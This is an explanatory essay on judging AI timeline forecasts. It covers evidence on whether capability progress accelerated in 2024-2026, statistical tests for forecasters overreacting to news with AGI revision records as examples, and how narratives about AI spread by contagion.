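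The "frontier", meaning the best score from any company, can also mislead. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024, still being updated in November 2026) separates the ECI by company. The 2024 break came from OpenAI, whose best score rose only three points in the 17 months to August 2024, from 125.8 to 128.9, and then 13 points in the next four months. Anthropic's models showed no such break in 2024, but their pace roughly doubled in late 2025. In nostalgebraist's account, each company sped up once, and the lead then passed from OpenAI to Anthropic. Anyone who credits a second, industry-wide acceleration to AI agents helping with research has to explain why it isn't the same gain from reinforcement learning reaching Anthropic a year later. The scores are too sparse and noisy to rule out either explanation.

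### The Mythos jump

Claude Mythos Preview's result could have been either a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. Anthropic's models had risen steadily for two years on the company's own version of the ECI. Mythos Preview then made about six months of progress in three. Wiblin found this shocking, since AGI would arrive twice as soon if the new pace continued. About two months later, Anthropic announced the model's successor, and progress over those months seemed to have returned to the old rate.

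Mythos's size is a plausible explanation for the jump. It was rumoured to have about five times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as Anthropic's previous Opus models. Larger models generally perform better, so training one earlier than usual brings some future progress forward. Wiblin expects similar jumps every year or two, whenever companies can afford a much larger model. Progress would then come in steps, and measuring it from just before a step to just after would make it look alarmingly fast.

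Wiblin admits that two data points can't settle the matter. At the ECI's recent pace of 14 points a year, a company would gain 2.3 points in two months, and at double that pace, 4.7. The difference is smaller than the uncertainty in a single model's score. Gemini 3 Pro's score of 154, for instance, had an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. Anthropic's internal index may be more precise, but two months was also too short for Mythos to have helped much with the research behind its successor.

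Later models made the reassuring interpretation harder to defend. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) examines a graph of Anthropic's index from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and concludes that METR's evidence rules out a jump alone. A jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fits the graph quite well. Because the graph identifies some models only by labels such as "Model 4", that figure depends on dprkay's guess about which hidden model belongs to the Mythos family, and few outsiders can check it. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

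### The faster fall in pretraining loss

The sharpest apparent break of 2026 is in OpenAI's pretraining loss. Cotra, Denain and their METR colleague Tom Cunningham fitted two joined straight lines to OpenAI's published record, leaving out one internal model. The lines meet in February 2026. Loss fell by 0.022 a year before then and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Other reasonable fits give speedups of four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report on METR's work.

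According to overfeed.news, OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. Loss would fall from 0.76 to that range in about five or six months at the new pace, but in roughly three years at the old one.

Much of the sevenfold ratio, however, reflects how slow the earlier period was. Loss fell by about 0.08 in the year or so between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, before the long flat stretch, so the pace of 2026 is about twice that of 2022–23. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up all at once. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described the model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as the combined result of two years of research. The figures are compatible with this, since loss fell by an average of only 0.04 a year from GPT-4's 0.91 in March 2023 to 0.76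 by November 2026. If gw is right, the fall should slow once OpenAI has used up its backlog of ideas and computing power.

OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that the published losses may not correct for the change. The newer method puts more text into the average token, which makes each token harder to predict. Without a correction, the figures would hide some of the progress between those two models and exaggerate the later contrast.

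Anthropic's loss curve partly supports a wider acceleration. Techkoll reports that METR also sees Anthropic's loss falling faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was flat.

METR found no matching break in the ECI or in its own capability index, which *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) applies to public models. In a research note of 5 December 2026, three METR researchers suggested this could be because models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens, for example when reasoning at length before answering. OpenAI's models improved greatly at this while their loss was flat. If those gains slowed just as pretraining sped up, benchmark scores could have kept improving at much the same pace throughout. METR presents the idea as a hypothesis,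 and reviews such notes less thoroughly than its full reports.

Even a real break in loss would be hard to translate into capability, because nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach. A fall from 0.9 to 0.8 would remove a quarter of the avoidable loss if that minimum were 0.5, but half if it were 0.7. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that OpenAI itself lists the unknown minimum as a difficulty, and that companies could manipulate the measure if limits on training were based on it. For example, a model that never produced the letter Z could be extremely capable and still have an infinite loss on ordinary text.

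### What would count as a real break

After a one-off jump, new scores stay a fixed distance above the old trend, whereas after a lasting change of pace the distance keeps growing. To tell which has happened, a forecaster should write down the old trend line and the suspected break date, then wait for scores from models that weren't used to choose either. If the ECI's pace doubled from 14 points a year to 28, new scores would be 7 points above the old line after six months. That is about as wide as the uncertainty interval for one leading model, so a doubling should be visible within a year. A 30% increase would take about 20 months to open the same gap, so one or two releases provide almost no evidence of a small acceleration.

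The growing gap should remain when any single model is removed, particularly an unusually large one. It should also appear at more than one company and on at least one measure outside programming and mathematics. An acceleration confined to those two fields could be real and economically important, but it would be weak grounds for bringing forward a forecast about living standards or growth.

The 2024 acceleration lasted through many releases and held up in Epoch AI's stability check, but the evidence for it outside programming and mathematics is limited. The break in pretraining loss is based on less than a year of data and is clear at only one company. For software tasks like METR's, the evidence supports a doubling time of seven months less well than one of three or four months. A forecaster who assumes an even shorter one is relying on a second acceleration that public data have not yet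 established.

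## Checking timeline forecasts for overreaction to recent news

FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) charts the AGI dates of 15 forecasters and forecasting groups. During 2025, only one moved his date earlier, while several moved theirs later. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their date moved it earlier. They may have been right both times, since the news was different. Or they may have overreacted, which means revising a forecast further than the news justifies, so that later revisions tend to reverse it. Economists have tests that can distinguish overreaction from justified revision, given enough data.

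### How investors treat recent gains

The best-known evidence comes from share prices. Extrapolative expectations are formed by projecting recent changes forward. In *Expectations of Returns and Expected Returns*, Greenwood and Shleifer (2014) looked for them in six American surveys of small investors, newsletter writers, chief financial officers and others, covering parts of 1963 to 2011. For the Gallup survey, they subtracted the percentage of investors who were pessimistic about the next 12 months from the percentage who were optimistic, then compared this balance with the market's return over the previous 12 months.

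Past returns alone explained 61% of the variation in the Gallup balance. When the past year's return was 10 percentage points higher, the balance was about 9 points higher. Investors' answers implied the highest expected return for the next year, 14.3%, in January 2000, two months before dot-com shares peaked. They implied the lowest, 3.9%, in February 2009, a month before American shares hit bottom. Over the whole period, returns were lower on average after investors had expected higher ones. Investors also put more money into share funds when they were optimistic.

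The Gallup survey had the most striking result of the six. The same comparison explained 13% of the variation in the survey of chief financial officers and almost none in the one by the economist Robert Shiller.

Barberis, Greenwood and colleagues (2018), in *Extrapolation and bubbles*, modelled how such beliefs could inflate a price. Their extrapolators respond to a weighted average of past price changes, which in simplified form is

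X = (1 − θ)(ΔP₁ + θΔP₂ + θ²ΔP₃ + …)

ΔP₁ is the latest price change, ΔP₂ is the one before it, and θ, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the weight on older changes declines. If θ is 0.5 and a share rose by £4 and then by £8, X is 0.5 × (8 + 2) = £5. If the same rises came in the opposite order, X would be £4. In the model, good news about a company raises its share price, the rise increases X, and extrapolators buy, which raises the price again. When the good news stops, the rises shrink, X falls and so does the price. The extrapolators also worry about overvaluation, and they trade heavily because they keep changing how much weight to give that worry. Such a bubble can begin with true and important news.

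Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer developed a related theory called diagnostic expectations, in which people exaggerate whatever recent news has made more likely. In its simplest form:

forecast = justified forecast + δ × (justified forecast − previous justified forecast)

Suppose new evidence should raise a forecaster's probability of AGI by 2030 from 20% to 30%. If δ is 0.5, the forecaster goes to 35%. If no more news arrives, the last term becomes zero and the forecast falls back to 30%. Diagnostic forecasters therefore respond to real news in the right direction but go too far, then partly reverse themselves, whereas extrapolators can keep projecting a trend after the news has stopped.

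*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in a laboratory experiment and in betting and financial markets. A typical model release is weak evidence about whether AGI will arrive by 2030, and there is one every few weeks. A forecaster could therefore overreact to each release and still respond too little to a real change in the pace of progress.

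### Comparing errors with revisions

Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, test forecasters by running the regression

outcome − new forecast = a + b × (new forecast − old forecast) + noise

If b is zero, revisions don't predict later errors, as we would expect from rational forecasters with full information. If b is negative, forecasters tend to revise too far, and if it is positive, they tend not to revise far enough. For example, suppose someone raises their forecast of the best ECI score at the end of the year from 160 to 170. An outcome of 166 would fit overreaction and 174 would fit underreaction, though estimating b requires many such cases.

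For professional economic forecasters, Coibion and Gorodnichenko found that b was generally positive. In a simple version of their model, forecasters give new information a weight G and their old forecast a weight 1 − G, and b equals (1 − G)/G, so if b is 1, new information gets only half the weight. As *Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?* explains, the average forecast can move too slowly even when each person revises sensibly, because people see only limited or noisy information. But Fuhrer examined individual answers to three economic surveys and found strong underreaction there too. So we have no good reason to assume in advance that AI forecasters behave like Gallup's investors.

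The regression needs outcomes, and AGI forecasts don't have any yet. We can run it on short-term questions instead, such as benchmark scores at the end of the year. We can also compare each revision with the previous one, which requires no outcome. Forecasters are probably overreacting if upward revisions tend to follow downward ones, and reacting too slowly if revisions keep going the same way.

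### Movement and uncertainty

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) describes a test that works on probabilities before anyone knows the answer. People who change their minds a lot should, on average, end up much more certain. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a probability p. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a probability of 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

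The proof is short. If a forecaster goes from p to q, movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

Rational forecasters can't expect their next probability to be higher or lower than their current one, because if they did, they would already have changed the current one. The average difference between the two, p − q, is therefore zero, and so is the average of the whole expression.

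Two coin tosses illustrate the rule. Before the first toss, the probability of two heads is 25%, so uncertainty is 3/16. If the first coin lands tails, the probability drops to zero and movement is 1/16. If it lands heads, the probability rises to 50%, then moves to zero or 100% after the second toss, for a total movement of 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, equal to the initial uncertainty.

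Now consider a forecaster whose probability of AGI by 2030 goes from 20% to 45%, down to 25% and up to 50%.

| Step | Squared change | Uncertainty before | Uncertainty after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to 45% | 0.0625 | 0.16 | 0.2475 |
| 45% to 25% | 0.04 | 0.2475 | 0.1875 |
| 25% to 50% | 0.0625 | 0.1875 | 0.25 |
| Whole path | 0.165 | 0.16 | 0.25 |

On average, uncertainty should fall by as much as the forecast moves. Here the forecast moved by 0.165 and uncertainty rose by 0.09, so the excess movement is 0.165 − (−0.09) = 0.255.

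A rational person could easily produce this path, even though it looks bad. Someone at 20% has up to a 44% chance of reaching 45%, since 20/45 is 0.44. By the same reasoning, they then have up to a 73% chance of falling to 25%, and from there up to a 50% chance of climbing to 50%. The chance of all three moves is therefore up to about one in six. Using Augenblick and Rabin's formula for a single path, we could reject rationality at the 5% level only if movement exceeded about 2.2, which would take about 35 swings of 25 points.

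The test therefore needs many questions. Augenblick and Rabin advise using it only when total movement across the data is at least 3, which would take about 18 paths like this one. The paths should also be reasonably independent. Probabilities of AGI by 2030, 2031 and 2032 respond to the same news, so together they count as little more than one path. The same is largely true of a hundred people's forecasts on one question.

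With enough data, the test does find differences. Between 2011 and 2014, more than 3,000 people forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events, and their forecasts moved 20% more than they should have. People whose forecasts moved too much on one event tended to do the same on others. Prices for sports events on the betting exchange Betfair moved by about the right amount once Augenblick and Rabin removed rapid changes that looked like trading noise.

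Forecasts can move too much because forecasters overreact to news, but also because they forget older evidence or because a crowd's membership keeps changing. The test can't detect a mistake in a move that starts at exactly 50%, because 2p − 1 is then zero.

### Why a median arrival date is the wrong series

Most public AGI forecasts are median dates, which neither test handles well. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in each year until it does. At the start of 2026, the median is about 6.6 years away, in mid-2032. If 2026 ends without AGI, the median is still about 6.6 years away, but that is now mid-2033. A newspaper might report that the forecaster had lost confidence, even though the forecaster's estimate is still 10% a year.

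A probability for a fixed date also falls as time passes without AGI. The same forecaster would give AGI by the end of 2030 a 41% chance at the start of 2026 and, if it hadn't arrived, a 34% chance a year later. But there was a 10% chance that AGI would arrive during that year and raise the probability to 100%. The weighted average is 0.9 × 34% + 0.1 × 100%, or 41% again, as the tests require. A fair sample therefore has to include milestones that AI has already reached as well as those it hasn't.

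Dates also have no natural limits, so a ten-year change in a median may be trivial if the forecaster's distribution spans centuries, whereas a 30-point change in a probability is always large. Augenblick and Rabin similarly prove that, for any sequence of expected values someone reports, there are circumstances in which a rational person would be very likely to report it.

Drift in a forecast date can be misleading, as Metaculus's question about "weakly general" AI shows. The question sets a lower standard than the site's main AGI question. In 2023, the community expected weakly general AI in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. By mid-2026, the median was September 2027. The forecast had moved 20 months later, but roughly three years had passed, so the expected wait was shorter.

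### The record of AGI revisions

No one appears to have published either formal test on AGI forecasts. FutureSearch's chart comes closest, but its method is informal. The chart's companion post on the forum LessWrong, *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026), warns that the forecasters define AGI differently and that some of the uncertainty ranges are guesses.

The most detailed personal records come from Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. They define AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The table draws on the group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) and two later updates.

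| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | Unknown |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | Unknown |
| November 2020 | 2030 | Unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 in December | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 |
| December 2024 to January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July to August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
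| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About 18 months earlier | About 18 months earlier |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier still | Slightly earlier still |

Until April 2025, Lifland's record looks more like underreaction than overreaction. He made five revisions in a row towards earlier dates, even though the passage of time alone should have moved his median slightly later. This could still be luck, because if each revision were equally likely to go either way, all five would go in the same direction one time in 16.

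The next twelve months look more like overreaction. Lifland moved his forecast four years later between April and November 2025, then about a year and a half earlier by April 2026. One reason he gives for the July 2025 change is "downlift", apparently the slowdown in METR's early-2025 trial. That result proved a poor guide to later tools. But he was also correcting errors in his group's model, which is a good reason to revise regardless of the news.

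AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the April 2026 revision, which helps us judge whether it was too large. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to four. METR's own estimate for models since 2024 was about three months, so this doesn't look excessive. He also cut his estimate of the 80%-reliability time horizon AI would need to replace a company's software engineers from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The lower requirement removes log₂3 ≈ 1.6 doublings, or just over six months at the new pace. This part of the revision is more vulnerable to overreaction, because the same model had already influenced his estimate of the trend.

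In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made the forecasts conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible, without, for example, a government slowing it down. Some of the forecasters had already been assuming this and others may not have been, so comparing forecasts from before and after the update is unreliable. In the update, Brendan Halstead gives a 60% chance that AI will be able to replace those engineers by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. If he regularly reports his probabilities for these same fixed dates, someone will eventually be able to test them.

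Metaculus has a longer record and many more forecasters. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that the community's median for general AI was 50 years away as recently as 2020. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* puts the median at 2040 in October 2022, and by early 2025 it was about 2031. It then moved later, to April 2033, in a copy of the question that Longterm Wiki saved on 26 February 2026. By mid-2026 it had moved earlier again, to November 2030.

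We can roughly convert these dates into the series of probabilities that Augenblick and Rabin's test requires. Metaculus also publishes the date by which forecasters see a 25% chance of AGI, so we can estimate the probability of AGI by November 2030 by drawing a straight line between the two dates. That probability was about 50% in early 2025, 35% in February 2026 and 50% again in mid-2026. Movement is 0.15² + 0.15² = 0.045, and uncertainty is the same at the end as at the start, so all of the movement is excess. This fits overreaction, but the movement is far too small to establish it. The estimate also misses any swings between the three readings.

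A better series is the Metaculus question *Will there be Human-machine intelligence parity before 2040?* (Anthony, 2016), which has been open since December 2016 and has attracted 2,800 forecasters. Kokotajlo's answer was 30% in 2018 and 40% in early 2020, and the community now gives 96%. Anyone with the full history could calculate the series' movement. If the forecast had climbed from 40% to 96% in seven equal steps, its movement would be only 0.045, while uncertainty would have fallen by 0.20. That would suggest underreaction, though it would again be a single path.

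Community forecasts also change when different people take part. The Forecasting Research Institute avoids this by questioning the same panel repeatedly. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers 264 AI experts and skilled forecasters gave in mid-2025 with those they gave in April and May 2026. They rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the skilled forecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of the participants changed their rating by no more than one point, 15% raised it by more than that, and 11% lowered it by more. These changes are modest for people who had watched the releases of early 2026.

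A forecaster who passes these tests may still be wrong. The same panel's median expert sees an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it does arrive, only a 25% chance that it arrives by 2039. Metaculus's 96% for 2040 concerns a different and probably easier standard, but the definitions are unlikely to explain the whole gap. Yet a forecaster who never revised either number would show no excess movement.

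Company leaders' statements are harder to use. In October 2026, The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* reported that Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, expected AGI within two to three years and had said, "I'm updating nearer and nearer." Neither test can be applied to this statement without a probability or a fixed date. If anything, repeated revisions in one direction suggest that the earlier ones were too small. The following month, Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* reported a more precise forecast from his co-founder, who put the chance of minimal AGI by then at over 50%, with 65% as a provisional estimate. If Legg is rational, his squared revisions from 65% should add up to about 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.23, on average, by the time the answer is known.

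### When projecting a trend is reasonable

AI forecasters can fairly object that the evidence from share prices doesn't apply to them. If investors knew that a share would rise 30% next year, they would buy it today until most of the rise had already happened. A share's price should already reflect every known trend, so projecting its past rises forward is usually a mistake. Trading can't raise this year's benchmark scores to match next year's, so capability trends can continue for years after people notice them, as the ECI's has. Greenwood and Shleifer themselves note that surveys can be useful for predicting inflation and employment, and suggest that returns may be different because prices balance supply and demand.

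The objection is right about capability but not about timelines. A timeline forecast should already account for the trends the forecaster knows about. Someone who expects the ECI to rise 14 points a year has no reason to shorten their timeline when it rises by that much. They have reason to revise it only when the ECI rises faster or slower than they expected.

Suppose this forecaster thinks AGI will arrive when the ECI has risen another 46 points, which should take about 39 months. Four months later, a new model scores 6 points higher, when the trend implied 4.7. If the forecaster keeps the old pace, their AGI date moves about one month earlier. If they decide from this one release that the pace is now 18 points a year, it moves about nine months earlier. In the second case, the forecaster is treating one noisy result as a lasting change, as an extrapolating investor does with a good year.

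After the August update, a reader asked the AI Futures Project whether OpenAI's Astra model had influenced its forecast. The group replied that it hadn't, because its forecasting model is already meant to account for a more powerful AI every few months.

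## Checking whether agreement comes from evidence or from a spreading story

A forecaster can pass every test for overreaction and still be repeating what everyone else says. If twenty people expect AGI by 2032, they may have reached that date independently, or nineteen may have picked it up from the other one. Narrative contagion is the spread of a story from person to person, modelled like the spread of a disease. It can produce wide agreement without any new evidence.

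### The epidemic model

In *Narrative Economics* (Shiller, 2017), the economist Robert Shiller urged his profession to study the stories people tell about the economy. By a narrative he means a simple story or explanation that people like to pass on, because it stirs others or serves their own interests. To describe how narratives spread, he borrowed a model that Kermack and McKendrick devised for diseases in 1927. It divides the population into S, the share who haven't yet taken up the story, I, the share who are repeating it, and R, the share who have stopped. The share repeating it changes at the rate

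dI/dt = βSI − γI

The first term is the flow of new believers, who come from meetings between people in S and people in I. The parameter β measures how often such meetings happen and produce a new believer. The second term is the flow of people who lose interest, at rate γ. Early on, when almost everyone is in S, each believer passes the story to R₀ = β/γ others before losing interest. The story spreads if R₀ is above 1 and dies out if it is below.

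Suppose β is 0.5 a week and γ is 0.25 a week. Believers then repeat the story for four weeks on average, and R₀ is 2. The share repeating it peaks when βS = γ, which is when S has fallen to 1/R₀, or half the population. At that point I = 1 − (1 + ln R₀)/R₀ = 1 − 1.693/2, or about 15%. If one person in a thousand believes the story at the start, the peak comes after about 27 weeks. By the end of the year, about 1% are still repeating it, though about 80% have taken it up at some point.

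An observer would have seen consensus grow for half a year and then give way to disillusionment, even though no new evidence arrived and neither β nor γ changed. The peak also depends heavily on how catchy the story is. If β were 0.3 instead of 0.5, R₀ would be 1.2 and the peak would be 1.5%, a tenth as high. Shiller concludes that an idea's long-run reach depends on how contagious it was relative to how fast people dropped it, and that wide reach doesn't prove the idea is correct.

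His main example is the Laffer curve, which relates tax rates to tax revenue. Politicians used it to argue for tax cuts. The idea that high taxes discourage work goes back at least to Adam Smith. In 1978 the journalist Jude Wanniski published a story about the economist Arthur Laffer drawing the curve on a napkin at a restaurant dinner four years earlier, in front of Dick Cheney and Donald Rumsfeld. Laffer could not remember the dinner. Wanniski also suggested, without any data, that American taxes were so high that cutting them would raise revenue. Newspaper mentions of the curve rose steeply until 1981 and then declined for years.

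A rise and fall in mentions doesn't prove contagion, since coverage of any real event also rises and falls. Shiller acknowledges that no controlled experiment has shown that narratives cause economic fluctuations, and that the economy may be shaping the stories. The model also doesn't account for people who stop repeating a story but still believe it and act on it.

### Attempts to measure contagion

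In *The Macroeconomics of Narratives* (2024), Joel Flynn and Karthik Sastry tested whether optimism spreads between companies, using the annual reports that American public companies must file. They counted positive and negative words in 182,259 filings from 1995 to 2019, using word lists designed for financial documents. They called a company optimistic in a given year if its balance of positive over negative words was above the median for the whole sample. Then they estimated, over 64,948 observations, how the chance that a company is optimistic depends on its own optimism the year before, on everyone else's, and on economic growth.

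The coefficient on everyone else's optimism was 0.290, with a standard error of 0.058. If the share of optimistic companies rises by 10 percentage points, the chance that any given company is optimistic the next year rises by about 3 points. This estimate uses only slightly more than twenty yearly averages, so Flynn and Sastry also compared industries within the same year, which removes the influence of anything that affects the whole economy at once. That comparison gave a coefficient of 0.276.

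Optimism also affected what companies did. Employment grew 3.6 percentage points faster at optimistic companies than at pessimistic ones, or 2.5 points faster after controlling for productivity, debt and past share returns.

These figures describe general optimism, so we can't put 0.29 into a model of AI forecasts. A later summary, *How Animal Spirits Affect the Economy* (Flynn and Sastry, 2025), reports that stories about particular subjects, such as new technologies, are more volatile than the overall mood and more likely to spread through the whole population. It also reports that stories that begin at large companies have an especially strong effect. Both findings suggest that contagion could matter a good deal when the subject is AI.

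In *Understanding Booms and Busts in Housing Markets*, Burnside, Eichenbaum and Rebelo (2011) model a housing market with optimists, sceptics and a large undecided group. People meet at random, and the more certain person may convert the less certain one. Someone whose uncertainty is 90% as great as their listener's converts them 10% of the time. If the sceptics are the most certain, the number of optimists grows for years as they convert the undecided, then shrinks as the sceptics convert the optimists. House prices rise and fall with the number of optimists. If the optimists are the most certain, the boom lasts. In both cases confidence determines who converts whom, and nobody learns anything about the future value of houses.

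Burnside and his colleagues chose the model's settings to match the American housing boom that peaked around the end of 2005, so its good fit to that boom is only weak evidence for the model. They also point to surveys in which more Americans called housing a good investment as prices rose and fewer did as prices fell, but people who projected recent prices forward would have given the same answers. More usefully for a forecaster, they counted 62 housing booms in 25 countries between 1970 and 2012, and 33 of them turned into a bust within six months. In their model, an analyst can't tell in advance which booms will last, because the data don't show whether the optimists or the sceptics are right.

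### Stories that spread because they are true

People also repeat things because they are true. News of a working vaccine would spread from person to person along much the same curve as a rumour. Companies might grow optimistic one after another because each had noticed that business was improving.

Flynn and Sastry tested whether companies' optimism reflected good news, which should have improved their performance in later years. Optimistic companies' share returns and profitability fell, and their managers' sales forecasts were more likely to prove too high. Flynn and Sastry also controlled for economic growth in the two years before and the two years after when estimating contagion, in case companies had correctly foreseen a boom. The contagion coefficient stayed between 0.235 and 0.339, but the lowest estimate had a standard error of 0.128, too large to rule out zero.

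Flynn and Sastry also looked for changes in optimism unrelated to business conditions, such as those after a chief executive's death, illness or voluntary retirement. Hiring responded to these changes about as strongly as to others. When they used the same changes to estimate how optimism spreads to other companies, the results were similar but noisier. Together these tests are good evidence that some optimism spreads without being justified, but they don't show that any particular optimistic story is false.

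For AI, capability measures can serve as the check that later profits provided for Flynn and Sastry. If a change of mood reflects evidence, the measures should change at about the same time or soon afterwards. It also helps to know how people came to believe the story. A programmer who gives an AI agent a week's work and inspects the result adds a new observation, but reposting a colleague's enthusiasm doesn't. Even first-hand reports are a biased sample, because people with impressive results are more likely to post them.

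### The mood swings of 2025 and 2026

Optimism about AGI was high at the start of 2025. OpenAI had recently introduced its first reasoning models, and in January its chief executive, Sam Altman, said, "We are now confident we know how to build AGI." Wiblin (2026) recounts in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought AGI was probably three to five years away. Dario Amodei of Anthropic thought a "country of geniuses in a data centre" was quite likely within two or three years.

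On Monday 27 January 2025, shares in the chip maker Nvidia fell 17%, erasing $589 billion of its value, the largest one-day loss in US stock-market history according to The Edge Singapore. The cause was DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose new model, R1, reportedly matched OpenAI's o1 on several important benchmarks. DeepSeek said it had developed R1 in two months for under $6 million, 3% to 5% of o1's reported cost (McKenna, 2025, *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap*). The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". Shares in power companies that hoped to supply data centres also fell, and one of them, Vistra, lost more than a quarter of its value.

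Five weeks later, METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) gave R1 a time horizon of about 35 minutes, compared with about 33 for DeepSeek's previous model. R1 did slightly better than o1-preview, from September 2024, and much worse than the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic had released in October. On a separate set of AI research tasks, it did about as well as the older GPT-4o. METR spent less than a week adapting its agent software to R1 and thought that more work might have raised the scores. R1 was also 5 to 28 times cheaper to run than comparable models, depending on the supplier. The story therefore had a real basis on cost but exaggerated how far China had caught up. In June, METR found that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models were still only about as capable as the leading models of late 2024.

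Enthusiasm about AI itself soon recovered after R1. In the spring, the scenario *AI 2027*, in which AI takes over AI research during 2027, reached a huge audience. Its writers expected AI to match the best human programmers about a year and a half later than it does in their story, but many people who heard about it took the story's date as a forecast.

GPT-5 scored 8 points higher on the ECI than o1 had eight months earlier, about twice the pace of progress before mid-2024. Yet in Wiblin's account, the public saw GPT-5 as a massive flop when it came out in August 2025. Anyone could have checked that view quickly, because METR's *Evaluation reports* dates its assessment of GPT-5 to 7 August. The model disappointed people because they had expected much more than the trend implied.

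By October the pessimism had spread to the industry. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and said it would take another decade to make them work. By January 2026, the Metaculus median for AGI had also moved later, to November 2033.

The pessimists did have evidence. Companies had hoped that training models to reason about mathematics and code would also make them good at messier tasks, such as organising an event, and this mostly hadn't happened. More than two-thirds of the improvement in reasoning models seemed to have come from giving them longer to think, and companies couldn't keep increasing that time at the same rate without many more chips. This made it reasonable to expect slower progress in 2026, but not to think that progress had already slowed. Wiblin notes that even on the most pessimistic reading of the data, AI was improving as fast in late 2025 as it ever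 had.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November, and over December tens of thousands of programmers announced that agents had become really good. Karpathy wrote, "I've never felt this much behind as a programmer." The model's time horizon did not show a matching jump. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists it as 4.9 hours, which fits the existing trend of doubling every four months.

Contagion could explain such a sudden change of opinion, but so could steady progress, because it can make agents useful abruptly. Suppose a task has 50 steps and one mistake ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time finishes 36% of such tasks. At 99% it finishes 61%, and at 99.5% it finishes 78%. Somewhere in that range, handing over the work becomes quicker than doing it yourself. Wiblin thinks this is roughly what happened. If so, the programmers were right to change how they worked,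 but forecasters who already expected the trend to continue had little reason to change their AGI dates.

These swings are hard to follow. In January 2026 Wiblin recorded an explanation of why timelines had lengthened, but the mood had reversed by the time he published it. He was still describing a wave of AI hype in July.

### Tracing claims to their origin

A forecaster who sees a claim in several places should find out who made it first, what that person measured and what they said. Sometimes all the versions lead back to one source, as when people repeated one carrier's figure as the growth rate of the whole internet. Much of the industry's pessimism in late 2025 came from a series of interviews by one podcaster, Dwarkesh Patel. His guests were experts who each made their own arguments, but the hundreds of people who later repeated those arguments shouldn't be counted as additional sources.

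Tracing a claim to its source also shows which details people dropped as they repeated it. Retellings of *AI 2027* left out its writers' later date. DeepSeek itself supplied the $6 million figure, and a forecaster would need to know whether it included staff, chips and failed experiments before using it to forecast the cost of future models.

The next check is whether the speaker benefits from the story. People who profit from a story have reason to improve it. Shiller cites researchers who call such people "narrative entrepreneurs", and other work suggesting that they can come to believe their own inventions. The heads of AI companies need to raise money and recruit staff, and predicting AGI within a few years helps with both. On the day Nvidia fell, the analyst Dan Ives, known for his optimism about technology shares, called the drop a buying opportunity. Critics have incentives too, since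 a confident prediction of a crash attracts readers.

A statement can be true even if the speaker has an incentive to make it, and company leaders see unreleased models that outsiders don't. A forecaster can weigh a statement by comparing how likely the speaker would be to make it if it were true and if it were false. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2030 a 20% chance, and thinks an executive would predict it 90% of the time if it were coming and 60% of the time if it weren't. Hearing the prediction should raise the forecaster's probability to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.48), or 27%. If a researcher without that incentive would make the same prediction 60% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false, hearing it from the researcher instead should raise the probability to 43%.

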